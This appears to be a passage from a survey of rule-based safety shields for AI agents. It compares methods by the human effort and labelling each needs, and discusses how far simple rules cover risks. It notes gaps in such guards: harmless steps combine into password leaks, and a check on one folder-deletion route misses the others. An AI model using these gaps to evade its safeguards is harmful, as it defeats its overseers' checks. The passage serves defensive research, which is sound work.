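| Method | What people still supply | Other costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rule learned during exploration | A description of the objects | Collisions, and a model that predicts the next state |
| Shield learned from experience | The rule and the categories it reads | Violations, computing time and no early guarantee |
| Instinct network | Hazard sensors and a reward | Violations in a simulator and no guarantee |
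| Rules drafted by a language model | Safety requirements and examples | Missed hazards, or human review |
| Rules repaired from recorded runs | The original rules and the yes-or-no checks | Labelled runs |

Most of these methods save little work on labels. In the invented example with five agents and three environments, labels take 90 of the 115 hours and the rule takes 15, so a program that wrote the rule perfectly would save at most 13% of the work. Language models can save more if they also write the detectors. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, o1 wrote the functions that check each condition, though such functions can fail, as in the kettle of wine example.

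### How far simple rules go

Zhang and colleagues argue that useful rules are "often easy to come by". In their grid world, a single rule against stepping into a neighbouring trap kept the agent out of traps throughout training. Their rules for the shooting game still helped after they changed the size of the screen, which made it a new game for the neural network. Wang and colleagues covered 750 risky coding cases with 25 hand-written rules. Their rule against pouring liquids onto the wrong objects prevented 96 household accidents by itself.

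These figures partly reflect how the benchmarks were built. The 750 coding cases consist of 25 types of risk with 30 similar cases each, so one rule per type is enough. The driving cases had less in common, and Wang and colleagues needed six rules for eight situations. *AIR* also reports that one rule often covers a group of similar risks, but that each new kind of risk usually needs another rule.

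Ma and colleagues argue that experts can't update safeguards by hand fast enough, because companies keep changing the models, tools and prompts. Steps that are harmless on their own can also be dangerous together. For example, reading a password and contacting an outside service may each be routine, but together they can leak the password. With 20 kinds of action, there are 190 possible pairs to consider.

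Simple rules are still an easy first defence against severe hazards, if the harm always takes a form the program can detect. If an agent can send money only through a payment tool, one rule on that tool covers every transfer, whatever else the agent does. But an agent that can run any Python code has several ways to delete a folder, and a rule that checks for only one of them will miss the rest.
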